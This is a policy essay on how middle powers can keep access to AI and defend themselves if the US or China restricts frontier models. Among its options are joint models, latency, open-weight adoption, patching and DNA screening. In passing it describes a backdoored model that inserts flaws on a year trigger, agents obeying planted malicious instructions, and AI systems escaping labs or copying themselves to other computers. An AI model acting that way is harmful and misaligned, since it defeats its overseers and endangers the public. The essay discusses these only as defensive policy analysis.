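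| AI latency | Weaker defence during a cut-off | Far less than a frontier model | Days to switch models, two years or more to build one | Chipmakers and developers of open models |
| Open-weight models | Defence that is some months behind | Free to download, but servers cost money | At once | Developers, for the next model |
| Chinese online services | Defence | Low prices | At once | China |
| Defences at home | Defence and some warning, whoever causes the harm | Modest | Weeks for patches, years for old systems | Software companies, for patches |

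None of these makes the leader show restraint, though a state with an alternative has less to lose when the leader threatens it.

### A national frontier model

After the June shutdown, Leicht's *The Moonshot* set out what it would take to compete at the frontier from outside the United States and China. It estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years. Leicht told Reed in a podcast interview that this would rise by roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay, so if governments argued for two years first, the cost would reach about $900 billion.

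Leicht had a group of rich allies in mind. For them, $125 billion a year would be roughly 0.4 per cent of combined economic output, but for Canada alone it would be more than 5 per cent.

Besides money, the project would need chips and a US licence to export them. Leicht guesses that it would take about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. By comparison, Japan's Noetra, a national effort to build models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 newer Nvidia chips, according to Brookings. Washington would have an obvious reason to refuse the licence, because it had just cut off Fable 5 for fear of what people might do with it and could not control a version built by Europeans.

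The engineers would also need American coding agents, at least at first. Leicht thinks that researchers without them would work much more slowly while American laboratories used their best internal versions, so the gap would widen from the first day. He suggests using American agents just long enough to build a replacement.

Governments have spent much less on Mistral and Cohere. In December 2025 the French defence ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral to supply AI across the armed forces and the atomic energy commission. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (2026) reports that France insisted on French-controlled infrastructure and on keeping the data in the country. But Brookings finds that Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia's hardware and on financing and customers from Microsoft.

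In December 2024, Canada promised Cohere up to C$240 million for computing power, and the company chose an American firm, CoreWeave, to run the data centre. Cohere has focused on models that businesses can run on a few chips of their own. Such models suit a ministry with secret files, but this focus has not taken Cohere to the frontier.

Leicht calls anything short of real competition "sovereignty theatre". The Strategist argues, in effect, that a country with a decent model of its own would find a cut-off inconvenient rather than incapacitating. Both can be right, because a tax office can work with last year's model, while a cyber command facing a foreign intelligence service may not be able to. The Tony Blair Institute adds that national open models built from scratch soon become obsolete, which makes them an expensive way to support routine work such as tax administration.

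Foreign companies may also buy a successful national company. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, and many in Britain saw the sale as a compliment at the time. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes it as a major strategic loss and recommends that governments take powers to block such purchases.

### A model built by several states

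The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that states expose themselves to exploitation if they adopt American or Chinese AI, but may fall behind economically and militarily if they hold back. It proposes that mid-sized economies combine their resources and develop advanced AI together.

The European Council on Foreign Relations has a similar plan, a "capability club" led by the European Union. Members would look for cheaper routes to advanced AI through joint research, pool their computing power and data, and share the results with poorer countries. France and Germany had already announced a Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025, meant to attract funding and the support of thirty leading researchers.

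The club's focus on new methods would benefit it greatly if today's methods ran into limits. But a laboratory with far more chips could copy a published breakthrough within months, or hire the people who made it. The council accepts that a new method would still need a large amount of computing power.

European funding has not matched the plan. Brookings reports that in July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and €20 billion that it hopes to raise from investors. Seven gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would have less than a quarter of the chips in Leicht's estimate. By comparison, five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on data centres and other investment this year.

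Brookings therefore recommends a narrower approach called modular sovereignty. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share large training runs and computing power but keep control of their own applications. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where buyers may reject a Chinese system however cheap it is. The partners also have decades of factory data to train on. Brookings estimates that this would still cost several hundred billion dollars, and it would do little for a cyber command that needs the strongest general model.

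Galileo, the satellite navigation system Europe built as an alternative to the American GPS, suggests how a joint project might go. In 2001 the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers to object. The two sides settled their dispute over radio signals in 2004, and Galileo began offering services in December 2016. Allies can therefore build a shared alternative despite American objections, but this one took about fifteen years. Galileo also didn't have to catch up with a system that became several times more capable each year, as a joint AI project might.

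Galileo also shows that members of a joint project depend on each other. Britain helped to pay for it, then lost its part in developing the encrypted government service when it left the EU. Members of a joint AI project would need to decide in advance who could switch the model off and what a departing member could take when it left. The safest arrangement is for each member to keep a working copy on its own servers, though each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

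Washington has more ways to obstruct an AI project than it had with Galileo. Leicht expects tariffs or reduced intelligence sharing, both of which would hurt Europeans while they are helping Ukraine. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter to countries that had signed an American statement on AI, which Reuters reported in August. The letter would tell them that Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, does not permit membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The apparent target was a new Chinese organisation, but the wording could also cover a capability club. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

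Middle powers have also shown little interest in a project of this size. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on them to act together. Nine months later, Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* found the response patchy, partly because countries such as Brazil and India don't see why Canada should lead them.

### AI latency

Some states stop just short of building nuclear weapons, a position scholars call nuclear latency. Japan has a large civilian nuclear industry and about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. It could probably make a bomb fairly quickly if it decided to. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) proposes that Europe do the same with AI by keeping the means to produce a "good enough" model in a crisis.

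A group of willing countries would run a permanent programme to adapt the best open-weight models. Singapore already does this with SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages built on American and Chinese models. The group would also invest in shared computers and data, and retain domestic experts who understand every stage of making a model. Government departments would practise switching between suppliers so that they could routinely replace one in a crisis. Ward-Jackson and McBride contrast this with a fully European set of chips, data centres and models, which others have estimated would cost $300 billion and take a decade.

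Switching to a model that already exists might take days. Building a new model would take far longer unless the data centre was already standing. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with an AI podcast, that a big data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, before any training starts. But leaving one idle in case of need would be expensive. The Carnegie Endowment calculates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. It makes more sense to rent the computers out for ordinary work, with a contract that lets the government take them over in an emergency.

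The nuclear comparison is weaker in two respects. First, a bomb built to a 1970 design would still destroy a city, while an AI model that was good enough last year may be little use against this year's attackers. Second, being able to build a bomb gives a state some leverage over its protector, because the United States does not want its allies to acquire bombs and so has a reason to keep them feeling safe. A second-rate European model would worry the United States much less, so it would give European states less leverage.

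This strategy can backfire even in the nuclear case. When South Korea tried to buy a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s, the United States pressed it to cancel the purchase and called the alliance into question. A state that advertised its ability to replace American AI might get a similar response. It would be wiser to describe the programme as insurance against outages, a purpose it also serves.

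A group would also have to agree when to act. Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of NATO's mutual-defence clause, triggered by events such as sudden export restrictions or the loss of online access in critical sectors. But a supplier that delivers new models two months late, or quietly slows its service, might never trigger such a clause. It would be better to let hospitals and ministries decide for themselves to switch away from the supplier after an interruption of a set length, perhaps 48 hours, and to require a joint decision only for spending billions on a new model.

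Ward-Jackson defended the middle course in *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht. He praised Leicht's essay but worried that people would treat such an enormous price as a reason to do nothing. His worry seems fair, because the ability to switch, which is the cheap part of latency, is useful even if nobody builds the expensive part.

### How far behind are the open models?

Latency depends on open-weight models being good enough to switch to. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, and priced them at about a seventh of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. ORF Middle East reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged V4 to be about eight months behind the American frontier.

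The gap looked wider in the British and American cyber tests, where Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts and the best closed models in six or seven, though ten attempts is a small sample. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, an attacker who can make ten attempts has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, about the same as a single attempt with the best model. Defenders may notice the failed attempts and stop the attacker first, so the gap matters more when monitoring is good.

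An eight-month lag also matters more when progress is fast. If the length of the tasks that the best models can complete doubles every year, a model eight months behind can complete tasks about 63 per cent as long. If that length doubles every four months, the model can complete tasks only a quarter as long. A state therefore cannot judge whether open models are good enough only by how many months they trail the best models.

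Downloadable models are probably good enough for most purposes. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that near-frontier models can deliver the benefits in manufacturing, health care and shipping. Cyber defence is harder. Ordinary criminals can download the same models as a hospital's defenders, so the two sides start about level, but a foreign intelligence service may have better ones. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* (2025), Leicht warned that countries might come to need near-frontier models to hold off attacks just as governments began to restrict access to them.

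Open models also make prevention harder, because anyone can remove their safeguards. Middle powers could sponsor open models that stay close to the frontier, but Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the United States would hate this. If the open version were always four months behind, American defenders would have only four months to prepare for each new dangerous capability before terrorists had it too, and American companies would have only four months to earn back their costs. The short preparation time would be as much a problem for hospitals in Seoul and Ottawa as for those in Chicago.

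### Buying from China instead

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese. A state that buys the online service for one of them sends its data to a company under Chinese law, and Beijing can end the service as easily as Washington ended access to Fable 5. If the state instead downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers, Beijing can neither read its data nor switch the model off.

A downloaded model may still contain hidden behaviour. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Nobody has shown that a Chinese developer planted something similar in a model, but a defence ministry couldn't easily rule it out.

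Carelessness may be a more likely problem than sabotage. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were twelve times as likely as agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the text they read. The centre belongs to a government that is China's rival and the model is now old, so a buyer should repeat the test on the current version, which Canada or Japan can do on its own.

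Using Chinese models might also reduce a state's access to American technology, especially if Washington ever sends the letter that Brookings describes. Kazakhstan has signed Pax Silica and joined the new Chinese organisation, so some states evidently think they can work with both sides for now. Chatham House warns that a state mixing American, Chinese and European products may make all its suppliers suspicious, particularly in defence. Such a state would also need staff who could make the products work together.

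A sensible policy is to allow downloaded Chinese models for translation, research and routine office work, keep them away from power grids and weapons, and have a second model ready in each case. This fits Tech Policy Press's view that the available choices change how dependent a middle power is but do not end its dependence.

### Defences that need no frontier model

The malware that disrupted English hospitals in 2017 used a flaw that Microsoft had patched almost two months earlier. Hospitals that had installed the patch were protected, regardless of who the attacker was or the US government's view of them.

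AI makes slow patching more dangerous because it helps attackers compare the old and new versions of a program and find the flaw that a patch repairs. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install a patch, and attackers need 10 days after its release to exploit the flaw. The hospital is exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days. But if the hospital installs the patch in three days, it is exposed for only two, which is safer than before AI helped the attackers. Patching that quickly takes staff and newer equipment, but not a frontier model. Fast patching doesn't help against flaws that attackers find before the software company does.

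Fallback systems limit the damage when an attack succeeds. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours. A more modern grid might have had no manual switches, or no staff who remembered how to use them. Governments can require hospitals and power companies to keep offline copies of their data and practise working without their networks, which takes some working days each year.

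To guard against biological misuse, a state can require companies that make DNA to order to check what customers order. These checks are often poor. A team led by Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent it disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Customers can also order from countries that don't require checks, so a government should require its own laboratories to buy only from suppliers that pass tests like Esvelt's.

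Disease surveillance is one of the few kinds of warning a state can produce for itself. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before doctors had seen any cases of paralysis, and the health service offered extra vaccine doses to young children across the city. The same kind of monitoring could detect an outbreak caused with AI's help, although to detect a new virus it would have to look for unfamiliar genetic material as well as known diseases. It also protects against natural epidemics, so the money is well spent even if AI never helps anyone make a pathogen.

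Countries can share much of this work. Chatham House concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together. Portugal can use a Danish warning about a new attack within minutes, and neither country needs Washington's permission to share it.

### When loss of control begins abroad

None of these measures changes what happens inside an AI lab in California or Beijing. Building a model in Paris would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, and patching a hospital's software does not make a developer's test environment better isolated.

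A frontier laboratory at home would add another place where an accident could start. If two laboratories each have a 1 per cent chance a year of a serious escape, the chance of at least one escape is just under 2 per cent. A third, equally careful laboratory would raise it to almost 3 per cent. The third might be more careful than the others, and its government could at least inspect it. But a joint project racing to catch up would be under heavy pressure to skip the same precautions.

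Domestic defences can still reduce the harm from an accident abroad. A ministry that keeps sensitive records separate from its public websites, as Australia did with Medicare claims, limits what a stray agent can reach. If the ministry also monitors for unusual requests, it may detect the agent on its own instead of waiting twelve weeks for an email alerting it.

In a worse case, an AI system might copy itself to rented or stolen computers in several countries. A government could order data centres on its territory to find the copies and cut power to the machines running them, and have banks freeze accounts that the system was using to pay for more computers. It would need the legal powers and the companies' emergency contacts beforehand. Each government could remove copies only from its own territory, so those in other countries would keep running.

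These measures depend on people still being able to detect and outmanoeuvre the AI system. Separated networks and manual switches might delay a system far more capable than its opponents, but they probably would not keep a country safe. No such system exists, and nobody can say how much time a well-prepared country would gain.

### Which options pay in which future?

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment argue that a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or other cheap ones. They name four possible worlds: "Chokepoint World" (fast progress, large gap), "Transform or Die" (fast progress, small gap), "Tiered Access" (slow progress, large gap) and "Adopt for Advantage" (slow progress, small gap). They note that the two variables are linked, since reliance on enormous amounts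 of computing power could both speed up progress and favour the leader, and that the world may move from one combination to another.

Australia, with its minerals and land for data centres but no frontier developer, would need something different in each.

If progress is slow and open models are only slightly behind the leading ones, Australia does not need to worry much about losing access. If a supplier cuts it off, Australian hospitals can switch to an open model that is nearly as good. The gains go to countries that use AI well, so Australia should spend its money on training staff and modernising services. Money spent on a share of a $500 billion joint model would be largely wasted, because a similar model would be available free.

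If progress is slow and the gap is large, Australia has no good substitute for American models, but it has time. Exemptions and supply contracts with the United States are very valuable, and Australia's planned mineral plants can open before the technology changes. A joint frontier model also has its best chance in this scenario, because a four-year project can catch up when the frontier advances slowly, provided its members can get the chips.

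If AI progress is fast and open models are only a few months behind the leading ones, Washington has little power to withhold anything, because Australia could soon download a similar model for free, and so could attackers. Australia would then benefit most from fast patching, DNA screening and fallback systems, and it would need enough computing power of its own to run the latest open models in defence. A national model that took two years to build would be obsolete by the time it was finished.

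Chokepoint World is the worst scenario for Australia. Laboratories have learned to stop rivals from copying their models, American export controls hold back Chinese chips, and open models fall far behind. Washington keeps the strongest systems from most foreign users. Australia's fallback models would keep offices running but would be a poor defence against a state with the best AI. A frontier model of its own would be more valuable than in any other scenario, but Washington would also have its strongest reasons to refuse Australia the chips to build one. Australia would then have to rely on whatever leverage it had built up earlier.

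Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that leverage over supply chains is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those that threaten middle powers most. One argument against relying on this leverage is that the leading power may try to take control of its source. Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, mentions a scenario exercise in which Washington tries to impose joint control over ASML, whose sales to China it has already helped to restrict. Asked about his firm's position as a choke point, an ASML vice-president said, "I don't want to be choked." Australian minerals are less likely to attract such an attempt, but they are also less important.

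Some cheaper measures work in at least three of the four worlds and do some good in the fourth. Patching, offline backups and disease surveillance help regardless of the gap. Contracts and software that let an agency change models quickly are useful whenever a worthwhile alternative exists. Computers that Australia physically controls can run whichever open model is best that year, whether Chinese, French or American. The Strategist suggests getting them by requiring foreign companies to reserve part of each new data centre for Australian use, and notes that the country currently has no reserve of computing power.

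The joint frontier model is the hardest choice, because it is worthwhile mainly if the gap between open and leading models is large and progress is slow, and it gets more expensive as governments wait to see whether those conditions hold. Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend keeping options open where the right choice is unclear, but they also point to Taiwan, which bet on semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before it could know whether the bet would succeed. Australia could keep the option open without committing $500 billion by sending engineers to a shared programme like SEA-LION and measuring every few months how far open models trail on the tasks it cares about. If the gap kept growing while progress slowed, the case for joining a larger project would be much stronger.
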